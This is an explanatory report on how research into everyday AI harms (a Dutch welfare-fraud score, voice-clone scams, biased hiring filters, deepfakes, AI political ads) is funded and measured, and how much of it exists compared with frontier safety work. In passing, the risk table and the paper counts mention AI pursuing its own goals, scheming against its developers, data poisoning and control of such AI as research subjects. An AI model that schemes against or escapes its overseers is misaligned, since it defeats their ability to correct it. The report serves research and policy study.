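# Public funding for research on everyday AI harms

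## What counts as an everyday AI harm, and who pays for research on it?

Everyday AI harm is harm that AI systems already in ordinary use do to people, such as discrimination, privacy violations, fraud or deception. Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations pay for research on it. They also pay for research on catastrophic risk, the risk of very large or irreversible harm, such as an AI-aided biological attack or loss of human control over AI. Much of the argument over funding is about how to divide money and attention between the two.

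Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as producing text, images or audio. People usually encounter a model as part of a deployed system, which also includes the product, data, rules and people around it.

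Pre-deployment research examines a model in the laboratory before release, and includes testing and alignment training (teaching a model to behave as its developers intend). Post-deployment research examines how a system affects people once it is in use. A laboratory test can show how often a model errs, but researchers have to study the system in use to learn whether a clerk catches the errors and who is harmed when nobody does.

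### A welfare-fraud score

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, which also administer childcare benefits, adopted a computer model to pick out suspicious applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked. The authorities built it by comparing past applications that had proved correct with ones that had not. The model gave an application points for each of several dozen risk factors it met, with more points for factors that had more weight, and the total was the risk score. Low-scoring applications were approved automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to a civil servant, who received no explanation of the score.

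One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. The government argued that this did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International rejected this argument because the answer changed how the authorities treated people. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also judged the practice discriminatory, according to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023). The resulting fine was €2.75 million, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

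A family's payments stopped as soon as the model selected it. The rules applied after that had nothing to do with AI. The authorities could reclaim everything they had paid because of a missing signature. If a parent they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and then refused to let the parent repay in instalments. Poorer families had received larger benefits and so owed more. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The government has since recognised just over 43,000 people as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). However, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays newspaper reporting that at least 20,000 of the parents who received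 compensation were not really victims.

Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The model helped decide whom officials investigated, and the recovery rules caused most of the harm afterwards. A laboratory bias test could have caught the citizenship factor but would have missed the signature rule.

To study such a system properly, a researcher would need the factors and their weights at each date (the model adjusted itself over time), every applicant's score and nationality, and a record of what officials did next. Officials would also need to check a random sample of low-scoring applications by hand. Without that sample, nobody knows how many errors the automatic approvals let through, so nobody can tell whether the score identified errors or only people officials had looked at before.

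Amnesty International had none of this and worked from the regulator's findings, parliamentary papers and records of debates. Researchers had more access to a similar Dutch score, for students suspected of claiming the wrong grant. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) was possible because the education agency shared non-public data and the national statistics office supplied group totals on migration background. In Spain, according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), the interior ministry declined requests to audit its system for predicting repeat domestic violence, and the Eticas Foundation then audited it from outside, together with victims.

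### A cloned voice

Liz Benz, an insurance broker in Buffalo, took a call from someone who sounded like her 16-year-old son, crying for help. Another voice said her son was a hostage and told her to bring cash to a nearby Walmart. She believed it until her son sent a selfie from the football game he was attending, as she recalled in The Standard's *'20 minutes of terror'*. Free apps can copy a voice, sometimes from a sample only seconds long. By the FBI's count, AI-enabled scams of every kind cost Americans more than $893 million in 2025.

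Laboratory studies of these calls mostly test whether listeners can spot a clone, and listeners do badly. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, 2024), participants took a clone for the real person about 80% of the time and recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and scored worse than chance, partly because they often mistook human recordings for AI. They relied on pauses, hesitation and emotion, which current software reproduces.

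These experiments probably understate the danger in one respect, because their participants were not frightened. They may also overstate what cloning adds, because a distressed voice may need to sound believable for only a few seconds, as an executive at the security firm Pindrop told AFP in a story carried by The Standard. Victims often cannot tell even afterwards whether the caller used AI. The Californian mother in CNN's *AI 'voice cloning' scams are on the rise* sent thousands of dollars and suspects, but does not know, that the voice was cloned.

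A researcher would therefore want recordings of real scam calls, the payment trail, and a way to tell which program made the voice. The program's maker might have logs, but there may be none if the scammer ran an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Victims' silence is another obstacle, since many who wrote to Benz wanted to stay anonymous because they were ashamed.

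Testing a remedy is harder still. In *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), a professor who studies voice and persuasion advises families to agree on a safe word. To find out whether that works, researchers would have to give the advice to some households and not to others, place simulated scam calls to both groups, and persuade an ethics board to approve the study.

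### A hiring filter

Suppose an employer uses software to rank 600 job applications from group A and 400 from group B. The software passes 180 applicants from group A and 60 from group B to a recruiter. The pass rates are 30% and 15%, so applicants from group B are half as likely to reach the recruiter. This can happen even if the software has no field for group membership. It might reward an unbroken work history or a short commute. If these are more common in group A, they act as proxies for membership.

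The Dutch student-grant score shows that this can happen even with a very simple system. It used three facts about a student: type of education, age and distance from the parental home. Holstege and colleagues describe how it disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background, and how that went unnoticed for more than ten years while the agency scored over 350,000 students.

Unequal pass rates do not by themselves show that a filter is unfair. Demographic parity, the measure that Holstege and colleagues apply, requires the same pass rate for each group. Equality of opportunity requires the same rate among qualified people, so researchers need to know who is qualified before they can calculate it. Employers learn this only about the people they hire, if at all. Under EU law, a practice that disadvantages a group can still be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate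 and necessary means.

So the researcher needs every application (including the rejected ones), the software's rankings, the recruiter's later decisions, some evidence of job performance, and each applicant's group. Data on groups is often missing because European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, health and religion. Holstege and colleagues tried to work around this with a program that starts with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which treatment varies most. It then tests, on data held back from the splitting, whether the worst-treated cluster differs from everyone else by more than chance would explain. For the student-grant score, it picked out students who lived near their parents and were more often in vocational education and more often aged 15–18 or 25–50. That matched the disadvantage visible in the official group totals. The method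 shows experts where to start looking, but it still requires the agency's or employer's records.

New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Auditors in general still struggle to get data, and the law does not always require anyone to publish the results.

### The seven domains of AI risk

None of these three systems had to be a frontier model. The widest list of AI risks to compare them with is *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), by a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Anyone can search it through the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, sorts its entries by the same domains.

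Slattery and colleagues did not rate how severe or likely each risk is. The right-hand column below uses the definitions of everyday harm and catastrophic risk given above, and other people would classify some of the risks differently.

| Domain | What it includes | Everyday harm or catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment, toxic content, worse performance for some groups | Everyday |
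| Privacy and security | Leaked or inferred personal data, attacks on AI systems | Everyday, unless the attacked system runs something critical |
| Misinformation | False information, loss of a shared picture of reality | Mostly everyday |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance, fraud, cyberattack, weapons | Disinformation and surveillance: everyday. Fraud and cyberattack: both. Weapons of mass harm: catastrophic |
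| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of human agency | Mostly everyday |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Inequality, worse jobs, concentrated power, races between developers, pollution | Mostly everyday; concentrated power and races can feed catastrophic risk |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, opacity, AI welfare | Conflicting goals and dangerous capabilities: catastrophic. Unreliability and opacity: everyday. AI welfare: neither, since it concerns harm to AI |

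Misinformation here means false information, and disinformation means false information that someone spreads to deceive. The childcare score and the hiring filter belong under discrimination, and both also involve opacity. The cloned voice belongs under fraud.

Fraud and cyberattacks count as both everyday and catastrophic harms because their scale varies so much. A thief with a free app can rob one family, and an attacker can lock one clinic's files. The same techniques, automated and aimed at banks or a power grid, could do damage on a national scale. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat scams and cyberattacks as risks of general-purpose AI, alongside biological weapons. The case for calling cyberattacks catastrophic is stronger than the case for fraud, because most fraud takes money that someone can in principle repay.

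Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues could classify by cause, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it. The remaining 25% span both periods or have no stated timing. These shares reflect the risks that writers of risk lists have thought of, and they don't measure how research money is spent. Laboratories may also be able to study a risk before deployment even if it arises afterward.

### Who pays, and how a grant works

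Research councils are public bodies that award grants after review by other researchers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is one, and Britain, Canada and the European Union have their own. Ministers or legislators set the budget and sometimes set priorities, but researchers largely judge the projects. This is close to arm's-length funding, in which whoever supplies the money does not choose the projects or control the results.

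A government institute has its own staff and a remit from ministers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, supplied part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. An institute can move faster than a research council and may get access to models that a university cannot, but its subject can change with the government's priorities.

Companies pay their own researchers and support outside ones with money, computing power or data. They are hard to replace as a source of evidence because they hold the records of what users do with their products, but they also decide what to release.

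Philanthropic foundations and individual donors can fund work that no government or company wants, on any subject they care about. Gifts can also support campaigning organisations such as Amnesty International, which investigated the Dutch tax authorities and gets most of its money from membership fees and individual donations.

At a research council, a grant typically begins with a call, a public notice of the subject, the sum available and who may apply. Suppose a sociologist wants to study the hiring filter. She writes a proposal with a method, a budget and a timetable, and her university submits it. Council staff check that it fits the call, then send it to specialists, who score it for scientific merit and likely benefit. A panel uses the scores to rank the proposals, and officials fund them in that order until the money runs out. If hers is funded, her university receives the award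 in instalments, subject to progress reports.

Applying for a public grant through an open call commonly takes most of a year, and a voice-cloning app may go through several versions in that time. Reviewers will also ask whether a sociologist studying AI in hiring can get the employer's data. If the employer has not agreed in writing, her proposal looks riskier than one that uses a public dataset, even if her study might reveal much more. Foundations and companies often skip the open call and approach a researcher directly, which saves time and leaves the choice of project with the funder.

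### What the disputes are about

One dispute is about which harms get studied. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched AI developers' technical documents and the papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination, hate speech and false information came up often. Addiction and loss of skills barely appeared, and ten of about 18,000 papers in 2025 were on cognitive and mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons: companies study what regulators require and what makes customers trust a product, some harms are easier to identify, research on some harms is likely to give quick results, and academic researchers follow the industry's lead. They concede that the list rests heavily on their own perception.

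Their finding is evidence against any simple claim that researchers ignore everyday harm. But it covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, so it would not include a study of a benefits score.

People also disagree about whether safety work should concentrate on the most capable models. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, arguing that uncertainty there is high, careful analysis is especially valuable, and other bodies, including a United Nations panel, cover the broader concerns. Supporters of this focus can add that catastrophic risks have to be studied before a catastrophe happens. Critics can reply that a points system with a few dozen factors helped to ruin thousands of Dutch families. The answer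 depends partly on whether research on frontier models produces methods that also work on systems like that one, and partly on whether money for one kind of research would otherwise go to the other.

Taxpayers could pay, through research councils, for the research that the frontier programmes leave out. Governments could fund it by imposing a levy on AI companies, which is a compulsory charge on an industry that is reserved for a stated purpose. Companies and foundations could also give more voluntarily. All of these arrangements involve a trade-off between independence and access. A researcher on a public grant is free to ask an employer unwelcome questions, but the employer can refuse to provide data. If the employer funds the research, it may share the data but also influence which questions the researcher asks.

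## How much harm do ordinary AI systems do, and how is it counted?

The broadest counts of everyday AI harm are counts of incidents, which the AI Incident Database defines as documented cases in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. The database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, and the yearly number stayed under 100 until 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Human editors check each submission against a threshold for AI's involvement, so the records are good but accumulate slowly. They lean toward English-language media and cases that drew a lot of attention.

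The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a second database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software collects cases from news in many languages, so it finds far more. It found 435 in January 2026.

Both series have risen steeply. Some of the rise probably comes from more people using AI and more journalists writing about it, so the totals can't be used to tell whether AI systems are hurting people more often. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey also surveyed business leaders, none of them in China, who could report only the incidents they had noticed. The share whose organisation had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the AI Incident Database's annual total rose by more than half. Organisations that had incidents reported more of them, with 50% reporting three to five in 2025, up from 30%.

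Incidents also vary in how much harm they involve. After the American retailer Joann Fabrics filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, scammers put up many fake copies of its website, and shoppers paid for goods that never came. Stanford HAI presents this as a single incident, and it would be one whether the sites robbed fifty people or fifty thousand. In the other database, the OECD's, the entry *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) covers fake videos from a whole campaign season. The entry's AI-written summary presents as fact that the videos are eroding voters' trust, but establishing that would take repeated surveys of voters.

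### Fraud

Fraud has the most detailed official figures. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from the public, and its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts total losses for the year at $20.9 billion across just over a million complaints. Of these, 22,364 carry the label "AI related" and account for the $893 million mentioned earlier, about 4% of total losses. The tables for victims aged 60 and over show that the FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to report yet.

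The label means that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. A victim who never suspected AI will not mention it, which makes the count too low. But someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading program" may well mention it, even if the scammer wrote every message by hand.

The FBI thinks the undercount is large because investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion in total, but only $632 million of that was counted as AI-related. It takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The FBI may be right, but the gap would look the same if most investment scammers did not use AI. If AI played a part in a quarter of the losses, the AI-related total for investment fraud alone would be about $2.2 billion. Investigators could narrow the range by examining the messages and recordings in a random sample of complaints, although even they could not always tell whether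 scammers had used AI.

Even if every AI scam were labelled correctly, the total would not measure the harm AI added, because some of these victims would have lost their money to an ordinary scam. Dollar losses also leave out fear. The FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at a little over $5 million, but that figure excludes families who were frightened by such a call and realised in time that it was fake. All of these figures count only reported fraud, and AARP, the American organisation for older people, warns that they are probably only a fraction of the real toll.

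### Sexual deepfakes

The best figure here comes from a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite. Of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. A survey has an advantage over an incident database because it gives a share of a known number of people and includes victims who never went to the police or the press.

A share of 2.2% is about 350 respondents. For the whole sample, the sampling error is only about a quarter of a percentage point either way. But if the countries had equal samples, each would have around 35 victims, too few to rank the countries reliably. A bigger sample would not fix wrong answers, which distort the results more when an experience is rare. If one respondent in a hundred ticked "yes" by mistake or misunderstood the question, those errors would make up nearly half of the result. Other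 victims are missed because they do not know that the images exist or will not admit it even in a survey.

Bengio and colleagues give two more figures that people could easily confuse with this one. They note that 15% of British adults report having seen pornographic deepfake images, which measures exposure. They also give an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, which is a share of videos rather than a count of the people in them. They cite reports of pupils using "nudify" apps on classmates but say that the overall prevalence in schools is unclear.

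Police figures are little help in counting AI harms. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion (threats to publish someone's sexual images) in 2025, but its table does not separate fake images from real ones. The 11,316 people under 20 in that table lost about $1.3 million in total, an average of $115 each, so ranking crimes by money lost would put this one near the bottom.

### Political deception

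The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American election advertising, has counted political ads that campaigns made or altered with AI. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that staff followed news reports of AI-made ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watched for signs of AI in the ads they were already tracking. They used estimates of the spending on each ad from AdImpact, an advertising-data firm. By May 2026 they had found 33 ads. Press reports of the project's later totals include IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) and UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*.

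| Count published or running to | Ads found | Estimated spending | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 73% |
| Early November 2026 | Nearly 300 | More than $187 million | Most |

More than 90% of the final sum supported Republicans. The project calls its totals an undercount, since no federal rule requires a disclaimer and staff can miss well-made AI footage. Staff were also more likely to find labelled ads because they searched for disclaimers, so the true share without a label is probably above 73%. Some labels are easy to miss. In one ad from Ken Paxton, a Republican Senate candidate in Texas, the label stayed on screen for three seconds, according to UA.News.

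Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the final sum was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The growth is certainly large, but the multiple is unreliable because the project had identified less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024, and a single missed ad could have changed that figure greatly.

These are counts of AI use, and many of the ads deceived nobody. One showed Democratic politicians in bronze armour inside a Trojan horse. Another ad showed an invented scene of a Michigan candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", though it carried a disclaimer. A count of deception would have to separate satire from invented conduct, and coders would disagree about the cases in between.

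Strategists told NHPR that the AI-generated political ads had not changed voters' minds (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026), and many of the candidates the ads supported lost. This is weak evidence that the ads had no effect, because a candidate can lose even if an ad misleads thousands of people. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to show the ad to some voters and not to others, then ask both groups what they believe about the candidate.

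### Discrimination

An applicant rejected by a filter cannot see what happened to similar applicants from other groups, so she has no evidence of bias to take to a journalist or a regulator. The bias appears only when someone compares outcomes across groups, as with the Dutch student-grant score. Loss of privacy can be just as hard to notice. A woman may never learn that a company's model has inferred from her purchases that she is ill.

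The available figures each cover a single system after an investigation, as in the Dutch childcare affair, and adding them up would not produce a sensible total. Stanford HAI points out that a fairness measure that works for a hiring tool may not suit one for medical diagnosis.

Organisations that use AI could compare outcomes in their own records, but their interest in fairness is falling. In the survey with McKinsey, 30% of organisations considered equity and fairness a relevant AI risk in 2025 and 22% were working to reduce it, both lower than in 2024.

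### An audit with 1,000 pairs of applications

Researchers without access to an employer's records can test hiring from outside with matched pairs. They write two applications with equivalent qualifications and experience, and give one a name that suggests group A and the other a name that suggests group B. They send both to the same vacancy, in random order, and record which ones get a call back. Suppose they do this for 1,000 vacancies, with these invented results:

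| | Employer calls B | Employer does not call B |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer calls A** | 70 | 50 |
| **Employer does not call A** | 30 | 850 |

Group A's call-back rate is (70 + 50) / 1,000, or 12%. Group B's is (70 + 30) / 1,000, or 10%. The gap is two percentage points.

Only the 80 split pairs help show whether chance could explain the gap, because the other 920 employers treated both applicants alike. If names made no difference, the split pairs should divide about 40 to 40, but they divided 50 to 30. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary from one such audit to another, is √(80 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000, or about 0.9 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.25 to 3.75 points, so the audit found a gap, but it could be trivial or severe.

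The researchers were also fairly lucky. If the true gap is two points, an audit of this size finds a statistically significant difference only about six times in ten. The number of pairs needed for better odds is roughly 7.84 × *s* / *d*², where *s* is the share of pairs that split and *d* is the true gap. The constant 7.84 sets the chance of detecting the gap at 80% and the chance of a false alarm, when there is no gap, at 5%. With 8% of pairs splitting, as above, the formula gives:

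| True gap in call-back rates | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 4 points | About 400 |
| 2 points | About 1,600 |
| 1 point | About 6,300 |
| Half a point | About 25,000 |

An audit needs four times as many pairs of applications to detect a gap half as large. Yet small gaps matter when many employers use the same program. If a filter handled a million applications from group B, a one-percentage-point gap in call-back rates would mean 10,000 fewer call-backs for the group, and an audit of 1,000 pairs would miss the gap about four times in five.

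The method has other limits. It tests the whole hiring process, so a gap may come from the recruiter and not the software. One employer may have only twenty vacancies, far too few to test it alone, so the result is usually an average over many employers. Matching also hides the proxies described earlier. If the software penalises career breaks and group B has more of them, two applications with identical histories will still get identical scores. To detect the penalty, researchers have to vary the career break too and find out how common breaks are in each group. They could test thousands of pairs quickly by running them directly through the software, but they would need the company's permission.

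### What weak figures do to a grant application

Poor measurement makes research on a harm harder to fund. When reviewers score a proposal's likely benefit, a researcher who studies scams can cite the $893 million figure. It is harder to get a high score for research on hiring software, because the researcher can only describe cases and explain why nobody has a total.

She also has to tell the panel how many pairs she will send, which depends on a gap nobody has measured. If she expects a gap of two points and the real gap is one, she will ask for money for 1,600 pairs when she needs 6,300, and will probably find nothing significant. Readers may then take her result as evidence that the software is fair. If she asks for the larger sum, the panel may ask why she expects such a small effect and whether it is worth the cost of measuring. Testing a remedy raises the same problem, because showing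 that a harm fell requires a figure from before the remedy.

Research on catastrophic risk can attract funding even though it has no tally of catastrophes to cite. Bengio and colleagues warn that waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Researchers who study discrimination could make the same argument, but it would probably persuade fewer people, because a harm that is already happening seems like one researchers should have measured by now.

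Better counts can be fairly cheap when there is something to count. The FBI got its AI figure by adding a label to complaints it was already collecting. Wesleyan University and the Knight Foundation, a philanthropic funder of journalism and the arts, support the Wesleyan Media Project's tracking, and students do much of the coding. There is no stream of discrimination complaints to label, so to produce a national figure for hiring, someone would have to pay for thousands of matched applications, repeated each year to show whether the gap was closing.

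## Which harms do researchers study most?

AI researchers write about discrimination more than any other everyday harm, although nobody can say how common it is. Privacy comes next. Fraud gets little space in researchers' lists of AI risks, despite detailed official figures on it, and the main AI conferences have published almost nothing on addiction or loss of skills.

Recent estimates of the share of AI research that goes to safety of any kind run from about 2% to about 12%, partly because the people counting define "safety" differently.

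### How much research is there?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses the broadest definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety released between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research. The yearly number roughly quadrupled over that period. ETO's newer figures, for 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 articles with an American author. These make up 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000.

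ETO counts research aimed at making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias, explainability (making a system's decisions understandable), resistance to faulty or hostile inputs, and alignment. A study of the Dutch childcare score or a hiring filter would count, but a study of voice-cloning scams might not, because the cloning app does what its user wants and the harm comes from how the caller uses it. ETO also leaves out most work on privacy-preserving methods, most policy research, and arguments about what fairness means.

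ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO built a classifier to label others the same way. The classifier sometimes flags irrelevant articles, so ETO treats its totals as estimates. The totals don't separate everyday harms from catastrophic risk. ETO's earlier analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, found prominent clusters of work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias, and others on data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from).

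*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three leading machine-learning (ML) conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as frontier safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Frontier safety accounted for 9 of 2,701 papers in 2019 (0.3%) and 999 of 11,979 in 2026 (8.3%). Most of the rise came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%. The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, but the three conferences have had similar shares, so the omission probably matters little.

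The post gives yearly figures only for frontier safety. Silva and Oduro (2026) provide the missing comparison in *Whose Safety?*, which sorts 69,290 papers from ten conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, into nearly the same four classes. Its ethics class covers harm that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which no one is accountable. That is close to everyday AI harm, though the class has no category for fraud.

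Research on everyday harms nearly quadrupled in volume between 2020 and 2025, but frontier safety research grew faster. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at 5–7% of all papers. Frontier safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) to 1,282 (6.4%) and overtook ethics papers in 2025. The lead of 69 papers is too small to trust, given how often two classifiers disagree about borderline papers. Frontier safety has a much clearer lead, 6.4% to 4.2%, at the seven technical conferences, which exclude the three devoted to ethics and society.

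Frontier safety also covers more than catastrophic risk. In the 55,794-paper classification, the largest frontier safety topic is interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, with 657 papers. Only 101 of the 2,328 frontier safety papers are about tests for dangerous capabilities, AI that schemes against its developers, ways to control such AI, or biological weapons. Silva and Oduro's count is 28 of 2,182. These conferences therefore publish far more on discrimination than on the catastrophes that critics often accuse the field of favouring. However, much work on catastrophic risk appears in blog posts, preprints and workshops, which neither count includes.

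### Which harms the papers cover

Silva and Oduro also recorded the main subject of each of their 4,226 ethics papers. About 1,000 were on matters such as regulation, auditing and philosophy. The rest were mostly about a particular kind of harm:

| Main subject, 2020–2025 | Papers |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 949 |
| Unfair decisions about who gets what | 883 |
| Stereotypes and social bias in what AI produces | 690 |
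| Systems that work worse for some groups | 205 |
| Copyright, consent and the origin of data | 190 |
| Misinformation | 187 |
| Working conditions, including those of data workers | 58 |
| Environmental and wider social effects | 33 |
| Surveillance and policing | 27 |

The three kinds of unfairness together account for 1,778 papers, or 42%. Privacy is the largest single subject, partly because the count includes work on privacy-preserving methods, which are meant to train a model without exposing the people in its data. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy.

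These totals include many papers on discrimination, but most of the research is done in the laboratory. About 69% of the ethics papers rely on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a test set. Only 4.8% draw on a deployed system and 4.9% on an audit, which is around 200 papers each in six years, and some papers may be in both groups. Only 25 papers are mainly about AI in the public sector. Thousands of papers cover measuring bias, but very few cover what officials do with a biased score, including how it combines with harsh rules for recovering benefits, as in the Dutch childcare affair.

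Chalkidis and Søgaard found a different ranking by searching for keywords in the titles and abstracts of papers on generative AI. Information hazards and discrimination had the most papers, followed by malicious use and then violent, sexual or illegal content. Between 2022 and 2025, no papers covered loss of skills and two covered addiction, one of them about software that suggests breaks to its users. They ran a similar search on the technical documents for seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. These documents had covered toxic and unfair output from the start and weapons and cyberattacks increasingly over the previous two years, but they hardly covered harm to users' minds.

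Their category of information hazards includes misinformation, but also factuality, which is whether a chatbot gets its facts right. A paper on making a chatbot better at answering history questions could count, even if the researchers weren't thinking about harm. Silva and Oduro's 187 papers on misinformation are a better guide to how many researchers study false information as a harm to society. By that measure, false information gets about a tenth as much attention as unfairness.

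Fraud is missing from both lists of subjects. The best evidence on it comes from *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which examines what developers and researchers expect to go wrong. The developers' expectations come from model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Of 64,116 cards with a section on risks, 85% had no real content in that section, and most of those still held the blank template. Rao and colleagues extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the rest and compared them with the MIT-led risk list, as a record of researchers' concerns, and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database.

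Developers wrote mostly about technical faults and bias. Researchers stressed governance, effects on society and loss of human agency, which together account for fewer than 15% of the recorded incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but both groups gave them too little attention. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between these concerns and actual harms, since the incidents come from news reports, which are more likely to cover a cloned voice than a biased hiring filter. The risk lists are also evidence of what researchers worry about, and only indirectly of what they study.

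### Why the counts disagree

| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Alignment, bias, reliability, explainability | About 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three machine-learning conferences, 2019–2026 | Frontier safety only | 0.3%, rising to 8.3% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Frontier safety, with ethics counted separately | 6.4% in 2025, plus 6.0% for ethics |
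| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading machine-learning and language conferences, 2022–2025 | Papers containing safety keywords | About 9%, rising to about 12% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different years. ETO's total stops at 2023, just before frontier safety research began growing rapidly. That year, frontier safety's share at the three machine-learning conferences was 1.5%, close to ETO's 2%.

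Researchers agree fairly well on what counts as research about harm to people but much less on what counts as safety, so the share of papers counted as safety research depends on the definition used. Silva and Oduro compared their results with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, using 4,317 papers that both had covered. Of the papers Roytburg and Miller called ethics, Silva and Oduro put 81% in the same category. Of the papers Roytburg and Miller called safety, they classed only 27% as safety, another 31% as reliability, and 32% as unrelated to safety.

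How researchers define a category can also change which harms they count in it. Silva and Oduro found papers showing that filters meant to block toxic text hurt speakers of African American English. These papers presented the harm as an ethics problem, although a safety measure had caused it. Studies also differ in how they count privacy. It is the largest single subject in Silva and Oduro's ethics class, but ETO leaves most of it out, and Chalkidis and Søgaard had no keywords for it.

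The choice of venues determines which disciplines are counted. ETO's corpus includes AI articles of every kind, while the others cover only computer science conferences, where safety is probably a more fashionable subject. Research on loss of skills tends to appear elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a medical journal study in which doctors who perform colonoscopies did worse without AI after they had got used to working with it, as well as surveys of chatbot users in marketing and technology journals. The count of ten papers out of 18,000 therefore means that AI conferences neglect cognitive and mental health, while other fields have taken up at least some of the work. The evidence is still thin, because most of the studies Chalkidis and Søgaard cite are one-time surveys of narrow groups.

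Classifiers also make mistakes. Chalkidis and Søgaard checked the company documents by hand but could not check thousands of conference papers, and they say they care more about trends than exact numbers. When a second language model repeated Silva and Oduro's work, the two models agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper's concern was central enough to count. Most papers pass that test, so the models would often agree by chance, and after correcting for this, the agreement was only moderate. Silva and Oduro's frontier figures nearly match those in the LessWrong post for the same years, but both teams used models from the same company, DeepSeek, and similar definitions, so neither result independently confirms the other.

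The growth rate also depends on how the research is defined. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) counted 992 "responsible AI" papers at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 29%. Frontier safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences more than tripled over the same period, from 101 to 370.

### Five explanations for the pattern

Chalkidis and Søgaard's five reasons for the pattern can be tested roughly against the other counts.

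One possible explanation is that companies study what the law requires. That would account for the attention to discrimination and privacy, which are both heavily regulated. It accounts less well for fraud, which is illegal almost everywhere but still gets little attention, perhaps because the law mainly pursues the scammer and not the company whose model the scammer used. China may provide a better test. In 2026 its internet regulator issued interim measures on humanlike chatbots that include limits on usage time and checks on users' mental health. If regulation drives research, Chinese developers should start publishing on addiction before American ones do.

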